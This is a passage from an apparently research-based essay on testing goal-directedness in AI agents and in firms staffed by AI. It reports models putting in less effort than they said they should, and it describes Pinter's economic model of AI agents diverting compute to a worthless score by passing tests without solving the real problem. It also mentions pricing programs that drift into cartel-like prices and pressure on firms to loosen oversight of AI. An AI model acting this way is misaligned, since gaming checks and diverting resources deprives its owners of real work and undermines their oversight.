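Most of the eight models tested, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored below 1. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. One wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" narrowed the gap but did not close it.

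A low score may reflect a competing goal, such as finishing quickly, which developers may have trained into the model. The tests also used only toy blocks, and far more capable models have since replaced the ones tested. Researchers could still adapt the method to firms. A low score in the Texas auction, for example, could mean that a firm lacked skill or interest. Comparing its profit with what its own traders achieved in a trial would help to tell which.

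A newer study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, changed an agent's environment in controlled ways. The agent coped well with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with intermediate goals. But irrelevant objects that looked like goals affected its behaviour.

The evidence on whether language models are coherent is mixed. Hadfield and Koh cite several experiments in which the models chose as if they were maximizing expected utility, and another that casts doubt on whether their preferences are stable. They also report that in a 2025 study almost all the models scored barely better than guessing on profit-maximization problems. Models have improved so much since then that this result is weak evidence about current ones, though greater ability doesn't guarantee stable preferences.

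Tests of single agents may also be a poor guide to how several agents behave together. Hadfield and Koh warn that when many agents interact, even slight differences between how AI agents and people behave can have large effects. They noted in 2025 that few tests measured how AI agents perform in groups.

### Whether AI staff would make firms more coherent

Nobody appears to have run these tests on a firm before and after AI agents replaced its staff, so any prediction is conjecture. Some scores would probably rise, because AI could handle details that aren't worth paying staff to handle. A small power company may not find a trading desk worth the cost, but an AI agent could prepare its bids and claim its tax refunds for very little money. A retail chain could set separate prices in each store. AI staff also have no careers or pensions to protect, which could remove both a source of inconsistency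 in firms and a restraint on them.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms to loosen human oversight of AI, because firms that insist on close oversight will be slower and lose business. Grace sees pressure in the other direction, because employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways, and they may want the same from AI.

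AI staff may also pursue something other than the firm's goal. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents care partly about profit and partly about a score worthless to the owners, such as one earned by passing a test without solving the real problem. Each agent diverts computing capacity to the score until another unit would add less to the score than to expected profit.

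For example, suppose that each extra unit of useful work adds 2 to profit, and that an agent that has diverted *b* units values diverting the next one at 20/(5 + b). The agent then diverts 5 units. In Pinter's model, when agents throughout the economy divert capacity, firms want fewer workers and wages fall, which makes the remaining useful work more profitable. If each extra unit of useful work now adds 2.5, the agent diverts only 3 units. But diversion also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt every firm's profits without affecting the agents' scores. If that risk cuts the expected gain from each extra unit of useful work to 1.6, the agent diverts 7.5 units.

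An economy can therefore have two stable outcomes, one with little diversion and one with a lot. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central answers implied a single outcome with little diversion. This is weak evidence, since the values are guesses from the kind of system in question.

A firm's AI agents may also harm other firms. Pinter's example is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If all of a firm's AI agents pursued the same worthless score, the firm might behave very consistently and still do badly on a test for profit.

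AI could also make an industry look like an agent. Hadfield and Koh describe experiments in which separate pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and they cite real-world evidence from German petrol stations. An observer might mistake this for a cartel with a common goal, even though the firms had made no agreement. One explanation is that the programs stop trying lower prices too early.

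Researchers could soon test some of this conjecture. If AI staff make firms better at pursuing profit, small firms that adopt them should start to claim refunds and bid well in auctions, while similar firms without them carry on as before. Some firms will also switch AI suppliers. If a firm then starts to pursue different outcomes, its apparent goals probably came from its supplier, as they partly did for small firms whose tax claims changed when they changed tax preparers.
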